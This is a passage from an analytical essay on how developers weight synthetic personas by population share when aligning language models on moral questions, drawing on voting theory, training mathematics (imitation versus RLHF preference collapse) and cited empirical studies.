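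This argument mostly fails for personas. Each persona writes or votes separately, so D's 20 personas can disagree, and D's whole weight doesn't go to the winning side. The rule also assumes that citizens' opinions are independent, but people who share a religion or a moral tradition tend to agree because of it. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) notes that two standard measures of influence are equal when votes are independent but generally differ when votes aren't. The rule would be more relevant if a developer first found the majority answer within each outlook and then let the outlooks vote as blocs, but there is little reason to discard the minority answers within each outlook.

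*Voting in the European Union* describes all the voting systems in the EU's decision-making bodies as compromises between the equality of states and the equality of citizens. In the European Parliament, the compromise is *degressive proportionality*, under which larger countries get more seats but fewer seats per person. No country may have fewer than six seats or more than 96 (European Parliament, 2023). Each German member represents about 867,000 people and each Maltese member about 87,000, so a Maltese citizen has about ten times the representation of a German citizen.

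In *Power Compromise*, a briefing for the Parliament, Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2024) compare two formulas that could replace negotiation over seats. The older one, the Cambridge Compromise, gives every country five seats, plus one for every 754,000 people or part of that number, up to the maximum of 96 seats. The Power Compromise gives every country four seats and distributes the rest in proportion to population raised to the power 0.8095. The table also includes a purely proportional allocation and a square-root one for comparison.

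| Allocation of 720 seats | Germany | Poland | Estonia | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 134 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| Cambridge Compromise | 96 | 55 | 7 | 6 |
| Seats for 2024–2029 | 96 | 53 | 7 | 6 |
| Power Compromise | 96 | 52 | 8 | 6 |
| Square root | 72 | 48 | 9 | 6 |

Pukelsheim and Grimmett chose the exponent of 0.8095 because it is the smallest value that still gives Germany 96 seats, which favors small countries as much as that limit allows. They didn't derive it from a theory of fairness. They also concede that the adjusted populations, such as the 42,439 "units" that replace Malta's 520,971 people, have no sensible interpretation. A developer who used an exponent for personas would have the same trouble explaining it.

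The political argument for the system is solidarity. A 2007 European Parliament resolution described the larger countries as agreeing to be underrepresented so that the smaller ones could be represented better. That agreement gives the system much of its legitimacy, but persona data has no equivalent, since no developer has asked B's holders to give up part of their share. The justification for the six-seat minimum applies better to persona data. Six members can come from different parties, so they can represent a small country's minority views as well as its majority view. Thirty D personas can likewise represent the different views among D's holders.

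### The same exponent in multilingual training

Developers of multilingual language models use power-law allocation for practical reasons. They have far more text in English than in most other languages, so a model trained on text in its natural proportions would learn little of the others. Training on equal amounts from every language would repeat the same few documents many times in languages with little text, such as Swahili.

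They solve this by sampling each language in proportion to its share of the text, raised to a power. Google's multilingual BERT used 0.7, and XLM-R, which researchers at Facebook trained on 100 languages in 2019, used 0.3. At 0.3, a language with a thousandth as much text as English supplies about an eighth as many training examples. The XLM-R researchers compared several exponents and found that lower values improved test scores for languages with little text but eventually hurt scores for those with a lot.

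This is a judgment about usefulness, but it also involves a moral choice. Averaging scores over the tested languages weights each one equally, regardless of how many people speak it, and gives untested languages no weight. To choose an exponent in the same way, persona developers would need a test score for moral outlooks. They would have to decide how much each outlook counts in that score, and the exponent would depend on that decision.

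In multilingual training, a low exponent makes a model repeat scarce text, just as weighting the world set evenly repeats D's 20 personas. New personas are easier to produce than new Swahili documents, but 250 personas may contain little more variety than 20 if the generating model produces only a few distinct accounts of what D's holders think.

### What developers have tried on personas

Song and Hong have tested importance weights on personas most directly, though only for demographics. They weighted the Korean set to match the April 2026 resident register in every combination of sex, age group and province. The weights ranged from 0.87 to 1.24, and the effective sample size was about 998,000 out of a million. This was an easy case because the personas already matched the register closely. Korean rules for election polls allow weights between 0.7 and 1.5 for these attributes, so the weight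 of 12.5 in the four-outlook example would be over eight times the upper limit. Song and Hong also advise anyone who uses a smaller sample of the personas to recalculate the loss in effective sample size.

Other teams select personas instead of weighting them. To match personas to survey respondents, Rahimzadeh and colleagues had a model answer demographic questions repeatedly as each persona, then paired each respondent with the persona whose likely profile was closest. This selection sets the demographic shares, but if the model guesses a persona's age or income wrongly, that persona takes a place meant for someone of a different age or income.

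Hu and colleagues used importance weights only as a cutoff before their optimal-transport step, and the cutoff seems to have made little difference. Whether they kept the top 55% or the top 95% of personas, the distance from human answers on one measure stayed between 0.16 and 0.17, compared with 0.22 for a random selection. The size of the final set mattered more, with the distance falling from 0.19 for 1,000 personas to 0.15 for 10,000.

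For moral outlooks, developers have mostly tried only half of this approach. Agarwal and colleagues collected equal national samples for PLURAL but did not weight the countries by population afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested minimum shares, mixtures of targets or exponents on personas chosen for their moral views. As a fairly cheap test, a developer could train one model on personas in world proportions and another on a set with a 10% minimum share, weighted back to world proportions. If weighting works as intended, the two models should side with D about equally often, and the second should be better at explaining why someone would side with D.

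## How the chosen shares change before and during training

A developer can set every persona's weight exactly and still train on different shares, because the model learns from the personas' answers, and some personas yield more usable text than others. Roughly,

group's share of the training signal ∝ personas in the group × prompts per persona × fraction of answers kept × average length × weight

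The developer sets the first and last factors on purpose, but the three in between can differ from group to group without anyone deciding that they should.

### A 5% group after filtering

Suppose a group makes up 50 of 1,000 personas, and each persona answers 100 prompts. A quality filter keeps half of the group's answers and 90% of everyone else's. The answers it keeps average 150 tokens for the group and 200 for the others.

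| Stage | Group | Everyone else | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Answers written | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5.0% |
| Answers kept | 2,500 | 85,500 | 2.8% |
| Tokens kept | 375,000 | 17,100,000 | 2.1% |

The last row matters when training averages over tokens, as imitation training usually does, because longer answers then count for more. Methods that learn from pairs of answers usually count each pair once, whatever its length.

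These rates are invented, but a developer could easily miss a loss like this one. The filter rejects 12% of all answers, hardly more than the 10% it rejects from the majority. PERSONA's 8.5% rejection rate is also an overall figure. The developer has to count the surviving answers in each group to see the change.

The developer can then have the group's personas write 9,000 answers instead of 5,000, or give each surviving answer from the group an importance weight of 0.05/0.0284, about 1.76, and every other surviving answer a weight of about 0.98. Either method restores the group's 5% share, but not the mix of views within the group. Suppose half of the group's answers take a strict position and half a mild one, and the filter keeps 20% of the strict answers and 80% of the mild ones. The group's pass rate is still 50%, but 80% of its surviving answers are mild.

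### Prompts, refusals and length

PERSONA gives every persona the same number of questions, so that step doesn't change the shares. If personas choose their own topics, the mix of people differs by topic. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, mostly on subjects the participants picked. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region did. If personas behaved the same way, Americans would make up a larger share of the abortion data than of the persona set.

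Refusals seem to remove topics from the data more than they remove groups. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer survey questions as members of 98 subgroups in Singapore, such as Chinese Buddhists. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, failed to give a usable answer about 6% of the time, and the failures were concentrated on moral questions. The model never answered whether homosexuality is justifiable, and it answered the same question about abortion for only three of the 98 subgroups. A developer who dropped the failures would have data on abortion from only those three subgroups.

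Another model, Sailor2-8B, failed even on a morally neutral question, giving no usable answer for any subgroup about how often people use a mobile phone. GPT-4.1 failed only twice in more than 20,000 attempts, so the problem depends heavily on the choice of model.

Length can also affect which answer wins a comparison. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, and participants still rated longer answers higher. Participants also gave lower ratings to answers with phrases like "As an AI", and even lower ratings to refusals. These and other features of style explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings. But if personas share this preference for longer answers, a group whose answers tend to be short will lose some comparisons for reasons unrelated to its values.

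### Copying answers or maximizing reward

Once the data is ready, the training method determines what happens to the shares. Suppose that 55% of the answers to a moral question say "permitted" and 45% say "forbidden", and that the model doesn't see which persona wrote which. Imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of the answers in the data. If p is the model's probability of saying "permitted", training minimizes

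loss = −0.55 log p − 0.45 log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when p is 0.55, so the model tends to reproduce the proportions in its training data, or the weighted proportions if the developer weights the examples. In practice, training stops before the loss reaches its exact minimum. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it will answer "permitted" every time, even though its probabilities still reflect the other 45%.

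Reinforcement learning from human feedback works differently. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts people's choices. In the standard version,

chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. A 55/45 split corresponds to a difference of log(55/45), or about 0.2. The developer then trains the language model to earn the highest average score, which is r₂ + 0.2p. That grows steadily with p, so the best policy is to say "permitted" every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a 51/49 split would have the same result. They call the disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse*.

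In the example where holders of outlooks A and B would permit a practice, the world target has 70% in favor, the user base 82% and the national census 90%. A model trained by imitation would behave noticeably differently under each of these targets. A model that purely maximized reward would permit the practice every time under all three, so the choice among them would not affect its verdict. Only the even spread could change the verdict, because it produces a tie.

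Developers rarely maximize reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a setting β that controls its strength. The best policy is then

new share of an answer ∝ starting share × exp(reward / β)

With two answers and a 55/45 split, this means

new odds of "permitted" = starting odds × (55/45)^(1/β)

The table gives the final share of "permitted" for three starting models.

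| Penalty | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 23% | 55% | 83% |
| β = 0.5 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| β = 0.1 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the cell with a neutral starting model and a β of exactly 1 reproduces the personas' 55%. A strong penalty makes the result mostly reflect the starting model's leanings, while a weak one lets the majority's answer dominate. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model, but in theory it leads to the same odds. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, adds that the implied reward in direct preference optimization is unreliable for answers that the starting model almost never gives, and undefined for those it never gives.

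Neutral starting models are also rare. Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B write pairs of answers and compared how likely each model was to give one or the other. These preferences were mostly close to 0% or 100%, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length partly explains this, since every extra word lowers the probability of a whole answer.

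Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over several answers. In theory this brings the model back to exactly 55%, but the simple version also spreads probability over nonsense, so they apply the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. On their measure, the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Both models are old and small, and a large mismatch remained. A developer who wants to preserve proportions would probably do better to start with imitation.

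### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters whose ratings a model learns from. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

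The researchers then divided the ratings by group, took equal numbers from each group and trained a separate copy of a model on each subset with direct preference optimization. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the results for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

| Ratings used for training | Quality | Difference in score |
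|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The choice of group had a measurable but modest effect. A difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in 100 counted as emotionally aware. These contrasts are also the most extreme possible, because all the ratings came from one group or the other. If the effect grows in proportion to the share, raising liberals from 50% to 60% of the raters would change the score by about 0.005.

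The direction of the effects is harder to interpret. Conservative raters had judged the same answers more emotionally aware than liberal raters did, and Black raters more than White raters, yet models trained on ratings from conservative or Black raters scored lower. Perhaps generous ratings leave a model less room to improve. The models may also have learned a different standard of emotional awareness from the one GPT-4o-mini used to score them.

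How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement between raters mattered more. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, and the researchers tried five ways of turning those ratings into training data.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
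| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of only the majority rating lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the effect of replacing male raters with female ones. Part of this advantage could come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings. The amount of data can't explain why averaging the ratings beat majority voting, because both leave one rating per answer. Keeping only answers with unanimous ratings probably did poorly in large part because it discards most of the data.

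These raters were people, but the training step works the same way whoever supplies the ratings, so a developer can expect the mix of personas to have some effect on the model. The developer should keep each persona's judgment, because taking a majority vote before training would leave the 45% out of the training data.

The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to synthetic personas. Even raters from the same group often disagreed, with scores between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Personas played by a single model are likely to agree more than that, which would leave less disagreement to preserve. Their opinions may also have drifted when a model wrote their descriptions, so less of the remaining disagreement would be real.

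### Answers that nobody could choose

Personas can only choose among the answers they are given. Suppose 300 of 1,000 personas would choose a traditional answer to a prompt, and each persona makes one choice among four candidates. At the 15% rate that Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary sets of candidates, 45 of the 300 would have a traditional answer to choose. The other 255 would have to pick a secular answer, and the data would record them as preferring it. Traditional answers would make up 4.5% of the recorded choices, even though 30% of the personas prefer them.

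Adding more traditional personas would barely help, since 85% of them would lack the same choice. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values, as Zhang and colleagues did, raises the rate to 60%, which would give 180 of the 300 personas that choice. In the same tests, the rate for answers that stress economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%.

The researchers also tested whether the difference survives training. They used the opening prompts from PRISM to build three datasets, taking candidate responses from one model, from PRISM's original 21 models, or from one model asked for contrasting answers. A judge built on GPT-4o then chose the candidate that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. Two Llama models fine-tuned on the ordinary single-model or 21-model dataset expressed that value hardly more often than before. When fine-tuned on the contrasting answers, they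 beat their original versions at expressing it in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

No people took part in these training tests. The same judge labeled the data and scored the results, so its mistakes would count in the trained models' favor. The judge agreed with hand-made labels 86% of the time on tradition and 78% on security. Such mistakes probably can't explain an improvement from chance to 70% or more.

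Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Each conversation began with three contrasting answers and one ordinary one. Persona datasets can more directly avoid giving a persona only answers that don't suit it. For PERSONA and PLURAL, a model writes at least one answer to suit each persona, which works if the model writes that answer well.

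### Who picks the finished model

The target can change again after training, when the developer compares several versions of a model and keeps one. Kirk and colleagues simulated this choice with PRISM's ratings. They drew a panel of participants, found the model the panel rated highest on average, and checked how much other people liked it. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to the US census. Others had 100 people who were all men, all White, or all aged 45 or over.

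Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. A panel of men tended to leave everyone else worse off than a representative panel of the same size did. White panels chose models that suited the population slightly better on average than representative panels did, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the White panels, even though non-White participants were worse off.

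Rankings also changed with where people came from and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of this variation is noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being someone's favorite when it appeared beside three others, so choosing any one model would have left most people without their favorite.

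PRISM's models are from 2023, and nobody retrained them for this analysis. A test panel of personas needs target shares, just as the training data does. If a developer trains on personas in world proportions and then lets 100 American personas choose the final version, that choice reflects only the American personas' preferences.

### Which groups gain from survey data

Tan and colleagues trained seven open models on the answers that 2,012 Singaporeans gave to 214 questions in the World Values Survey. They excluded subgroups with fewer than 30 respondents, which left 98. They used 50 of these to teach the models to predict a subgroup's most common answer to each question, and kept the other 48 for testing. Each of the 50 got 214 training examples regardless of its size, so Malays, with 236 respondents, had as many as ethnic Chinese, with 1,549.

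The 48 test subgroups combined attributes that were not combined in the training data, such as age and ethnicity. Training raised average accuracy on these subgroups from 45.0% to 62.4%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4.1 without such training. Accuracy rose for every subgroup, but much more for some than for others.

| Subgroup | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
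| Indian Hindus | 44.3% | 66.9% | 22.6 |
| Malays aged 25–34 | 41.2% | 61.9% | 20.7 |
| Chinese aged 25–34 | 48.5% | 67.7% | 19.2 |
| Malays aged 35–44 | 38.1% | 56.9% | 18.8 |
| Chinese Protestants | 49.4% | 67.0% | 17.6 |
| Malays aged 55–64 | 39.7% | 55.2% | 15.5 |

Indian Hindus almost caught up with Chinese Protestants, who had started well ahead. Malays aged 55 to 64 started near the bottom and gained the least. Tan and colleagues suggest that some groups are easier to learn because their values fit the model's existing leanings.

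They conclude that training narrowed the gaps between subgroups in accuracy but widened them in the size of the models' errors, though this depends on how one measures a gap. They divide the difference between the best and worst subgroups by the larger of the two figures, which makes accuracy gaps look smaller as accuracy rises and error gaps look larger as errors shrink. In absolute terms, their averages for age and ethnicity show the opposite. The accuracy gap grew from 10.8 to 12.5 points, and the error gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1. By either measure, Malays aged 55 to 64 had the worst results, despite equal numbers of training examples for each subgroup.

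The study has two limits that matter for moral data. A subgroup's most common answer leaves out everyone who disagrees with it, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. A model could score 100% and still never express the view of 45% of older Malays. The training also carried over only weakly to conversation. Another model compared the values in the trained models' free-text explanations with those in GPT-4.1's, and the trained models' win rate rose by only 2.2 points on average.

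### The comparison nobody seems to have made

None of this shows directly how changing the target affects a trained model. Testing that would require training the same model several times on personas from one pool, changing only the shares. No published study appears to do this, although the literature is large and one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest experiments vary something other than the shares.

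Paglieri and colleagues compared persona sets by their coverage and their match with human traits, without training a model on each. *PIKA* (2025) reports almost identical results from models trained on three random subsets of one persona-based dataset. However, random subsets of the same data have nearly the same mix of personas, so this shows that chance matters little but doesn't test whether the mix matters. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) varied how many models wrote the training data. Ali and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the mix, but they varied human raters rather than personas and compared only groups at opposite extremes.

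The missing experiment would need little new technology. A developer could draw a set of personas for each target from one pool with known outlooks. Every set should supply the same number of tokens after filtering, because otherwise a difference in quantity could be mistaken for a difference in values. Each target would need several training runs, since variation between runs could hide an effect as small as those Ali and colleagues found. The developer should also run the comparison once with imitation and once with a reward model, because the target might matter with one method but not the other.

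People's choices would be a useful check on the choices personas make. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of prompts and answers. A researcher could reweight those people to match different target shares, train a model on each version, and see whether the models differ from one another in similar ways to models trained on personas' choices.

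## Whether population shares should decide moral weight

If a developer solved every practical problem, the personas would match their target, speak convincingly for real people and keep their shares through training. In the example with four outlooks, the model could then permit the disputed practice 70% of the time under the world target and 90% under the national census. It would still be unclear why either figure should decide how a model answers a moral question. All four targets rest on the assumption that a count can settle this, and they differ only in who or what is counted.

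### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Social choice* is the general term for procedures that turn many people's views into one decision. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines proposals to base an AI system's ethics on such a procedure, and argues that society has no single combined view for a designer to discover. The result depends on three decisions:

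- *standing*, or whose views count
- *measurement*, or how the designer finds out what those views are
- *aggregation*, or how the designer combines them

The designer has to make these decisions in advance, because a vote can't settle who takes part in it. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and other countries began with men voting to allow it.

Choosing a target is mainly a decision about whose views count. Matching a census gives weight to a country's residents, and matching a user base gives it to customers. An even spread gives each view the same weight however many people hold it, so a person has more influence when fewer others agree with them. In the example, 2% of the world's people hold D and 45% hold B, but the two views get equal shares, so one holder of D counts for as much as 22.5 holders of B.

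How values are measured can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, where later benefits matter more than immediate ones, to infinity, where later benefits don't matter at all. Much of this range seems to come from differences in method. Baum also describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A persona built from this person's survey answers would favor saving energy, while one built from their driving records would favor speed.

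Even when the shares and the views are fixed, the method of aggregation can reverse the result. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas for scoring an answer from people's ratings of it:

score = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is one person's rating and α is the designer's aversion to inequality. When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average. When α is 1, it is the geometric mean, which low ratings pull down more than they do the average. As α approaches infinity, only the lowest rating matters.

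Suppose 70% of people would permit a practice and 30% would forbid it. Answer 1 tells the user that the practice is fine, and answer 2 explains both positions. With invented ratings between 0 and 1, the scores are:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the 70% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Rating from the 30% | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Score when α = 0 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Score when α = 1 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
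| Score as α approaches infinity | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The population is the same in every row, but answer 1 wins only under the ordinary average. Some people would also object to being included in the table. Baum notes that many people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything else, and any finite rating misrepresents them.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish this combining of people's views from moral aggregation, which combines the values at stake in a decision. A developer can use a census to help combine people's views, but not to determine how heavily a patient's wishes should weigh against a doctor's conscience.

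Seth Baum concludes that developers can't avoid moral decisions by matching personas to census shares, because they must still decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation), all of which are moral decisions. Counting people can reduce how much designers impose their own views, but can't eliminate it.

### Common views and right ones

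The most basic objection to all four targets is that a view doesn't become right by being common. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that facts about what people do or believe can't establish what they ought to do, since people could be mistaken. An AI system therefore can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and Gabriel thinks that because present morality may contain similar errors, it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to it. Batzner and colleagues quote an earlier warning that in models that combine many people's judgments, "the average view is implicitly identified with moral correctness".

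Someone could reply that a view's popularity is at least evidence for it. The best-known argument of this kind is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters judge independently, then the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The theorem can also work in reverse:

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 1,001 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
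|---|---|---|
| 51% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% | 26% | 2% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a disputed moral question. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) add in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original conditions, although weaker versions exist. The argument also works only if moral questions have objectively correct answers, and many people favor voting because they doubt that such answers exist or that anyone can identify them.

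Personas are an especially poor jury because one model usually plays all of them, so they share its mistakes. If the errors of any two personas had a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand personas would provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more would hardly help.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares two ways disagreement can guide a decision. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, so their beliefs are evidence about a fact. Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkeling. There is no fact for them to find, so they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because it isn't obvious which case it resembles. A decision-maker could also apply a moral principle and largely ignore who believes what.

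These approaches use the same 70% figure differently. As evidence, it suggests that the practice is probably permissible. If it is input to a compromise, the other 30% should get something too, perhaps an answer that explains their position. If the model applies a principle, the figure may not matter. Robinson argues that the choice of approach should depend on moral risk, meaning how bad it would be to get the decision wrong. A target distribution doesn't settle that choice, so a developer who publishes one should also explain what the shares are for.

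### Fairness without moral proof

Gabriel thinks that alignment requires principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, not the one true morality. Every major theory in Western philosophy either has implications that seem badly wrong or leaves too much undecided. Even a developer who found the true theory couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, and building it into powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it.

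Population shares matter less to this task than one might expect. Gabriel describes three ways to find fair principles, and only one of them depends on counting people:

- An *overlapping consensus* is a set of principles that people with different outlooks accept for their own reasons. Religious and secular people might both accept human rights, for example. What matters is whether each main outlook can accept the principle, so a persona set needs to cover them all but doesn't need to match their shares.
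- John Rawls's *veil of ignorance* is a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and, more tentatively, human control and some protection for the worst-off.
- Voting gives everyone an equal say, and it can also make a decision *legitimate*, meaning that people have a reason to accept it even if they would have preferred another.

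A persona set matched to the population lacks what makes a vote legitimate, although it resembles a vote more than other persona sets do. Voters know what they are deciding, can argue with each other beforehand, and have endorsed the procedure or at least taken part in it. A persona can't endorse anything on behalf of the person it resembles. At best, a persona set predicts how a vote would go, as an opinion poll does, and a poll is not an acceptable substitute for an election.

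Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that developers must be able to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects. They argue that principles that come from a fair process provide this justification, while common goals such as being "helpful, honest and harmless" don't. By that standard, telling a holder of D that 2% of the personas share their view is a poor justification if nobody asked any holders of D how the model should treat them.

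A developer needs more legitimacy when people are less free to use something else. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket if its owner can easily shop elsewhere, but its designers are forcing their values on people if everyone has to shop through it. On this view, a small developer may give its model an unusual outlook without consulting anyone, while the maker of a dominant assistant owes the public more. Having several brands to choose from helps only if they differ, but the 21 models Zhang and colleagues tested gave almost uniformly secular answers.

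### The model's job

How much population shares matter also depends on what the model should do with moral disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable views. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a requested perspective. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

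| Kind of pluralism | A question about assisted dying | What the personas need | Most suitable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | The model explains the main positions | Enough good advocates for every reasonable position | Minimum share for each view, or an even spread |
| Steerable | The model argues as a Catholic, if asked | Accurate personas for each view that users may request | Similar numbers for each view, with user data as a guide to demand |
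| Distributional | The model's answers match a public's proportions | Correct shares, including within each group | The census or world population that the model is meant to represent |

Wu and Bodhwani point out that Overton pluralism is measured against a set of views that people have supplied or confirmed, which need not include how common each view is. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives directly. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another model to summarize their answers.

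Population shares can still be useful in a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that answers could include how much support each view has, which would reduce the risk of false balance. A user would then learn that most people permit the practice and also why some forbid it. This requires accurate survey figures rather than proportional personas.

Population shares hardly matter for a steerable model, because a user who asks for a Jain perspective wants an accurate one whether Jains are 0.4% of a country or 40%. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a change in the answer isn't enough. If a model asked to answer as a Jain merely sounds more religious, it hasn't given the user a Jain perspective. Broad labels also encourage stereotypes, so the developer needs to represent each view with several personas who disagree with one another.

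Distributional pluralism is the only one of the three that needs exact shares. It suits research tasks, such as testing a survey before sending it out, but it suits an adviser badly. If a woman asks whether she may help her dying father end his life, a model that matches the world population in the example would have a 70% chance of giving her a permissive answer and a 30% chance of giving her a prohibitive one, so the advice she got would depend on chance.

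Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general model such as ChatGPT, but don't answer. They also warn that a proportional model will often repeat a harmful view if that view is common.

Their measurements suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce this kind of pluralism. They compared models' answers with those of the US public on a distance scale where 0 means identical. The distance for Gemma 7B, a small Google model, rose from 0.36 before training on instructions and preferences to 0.52 afterwards, and for Llama 2 13B it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. These models are old, but the results show that a developer who wants population proportions has to train for them.

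One model can't always do all three jobs, and Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict. A developer of a general assistant could use different persona sets for different parts of the training data, but would then have to choose a target for each part.

### Cruel and dehumanizing views

Some people think that members of another ethnic group are less than human. A set of personas that accurately matched the population or a model's users would include people with this view, and a set spread evenly across views could greatly overrepresent them. Whether such personas belong in a set depends on their role. If they play users, they can help a model learn to respond to hatred. A simulation of public opinion would be inaccurate without them. But if they judge which answers are better, they will teach the model to prefer contemptuous ones.

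The case for counting people rests on the idea that everyone has equal moral standing, so it can't justify giving weight to a view that denies some people that standing. This is a principled reason to exclude judges who hold such views. Gabriel reaches a similar conclusion about national targets, and says that AI may need built-in limits on oppressive practices "even if these practices command widespread support". Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate for such limits.

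This reasoning excludes clear cases but doesn't settle disputed ones. Many opponents of abortion believe that supporters of abortion rights deny the standing of the unborn, and many supporters believe that opponents deny the standing of women. If a developer excluded everyone accused of denying somebody's standing, few people would be left on either side.

Somebody therefore has to decide what to exclude, and people disagree about that. In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, so a rule against "toxic" answers will be looser or stricter depending on who applies it. Baum raises the same problem with excluding antisocial people, because ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over time.

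Setting no limits on whose views count doesn't avoid the problem. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. A small group repeatedly sent it abusive messages, and it soon began posting obscenities. Because Microsoft had set no limits, the users who sent the most messages had most of the influence.

Exclusion also changes the shares of everyone who remains:

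new share of a view = its target share ÷ total target share of all permitted views

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World target | 25% | 45% | 28% | 2% |
| After excluding D | 25.5% | 45.9% | 28.6% | – |
| After excluding C | 34.7% | 62.5% | – | 2.8% |

Removing D barely affects the others, but removing C turns B from the largest minority into a clear majority. The developer can limit such effects by excluding judgments instead of people. Someone with hateful views about migrants may have an ordinary opinion about assisted dying, and dropping that person entirely would also remove them from the count for their age group, region and religion.

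A developer's own rules override any target. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid their models to help build biological weapons, and they wouldn't change that if a survey showed wide support for allowing it. Such rules are defensible because the harm would fall on people who never agreed to it. But they mean that a claim such as "our model reflects the world's values" is true only of the questions the rules leave open. A developer could make the claim honestly by publishing the excluded views and the share of personas that each exclusion removed.

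### People and animals that nobody counts

No census or user log includes people who don't exist yet, although decisions about climate or nuclear waste may affect them more than anyone alive. Baum notes that the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber the living. If there will be 100 of them for every person alive today, equal shares would give them 99% of the personas, and the developer would have to invent all their opinions.

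The usual solution is a *proxy*, a living person who speaks for someone who can't. For example, a developer could reserve 5% of the personas for advocates of future generations. But nobody can check whether the advocates are right, and no population figure supports 5% over 1% or 50%.

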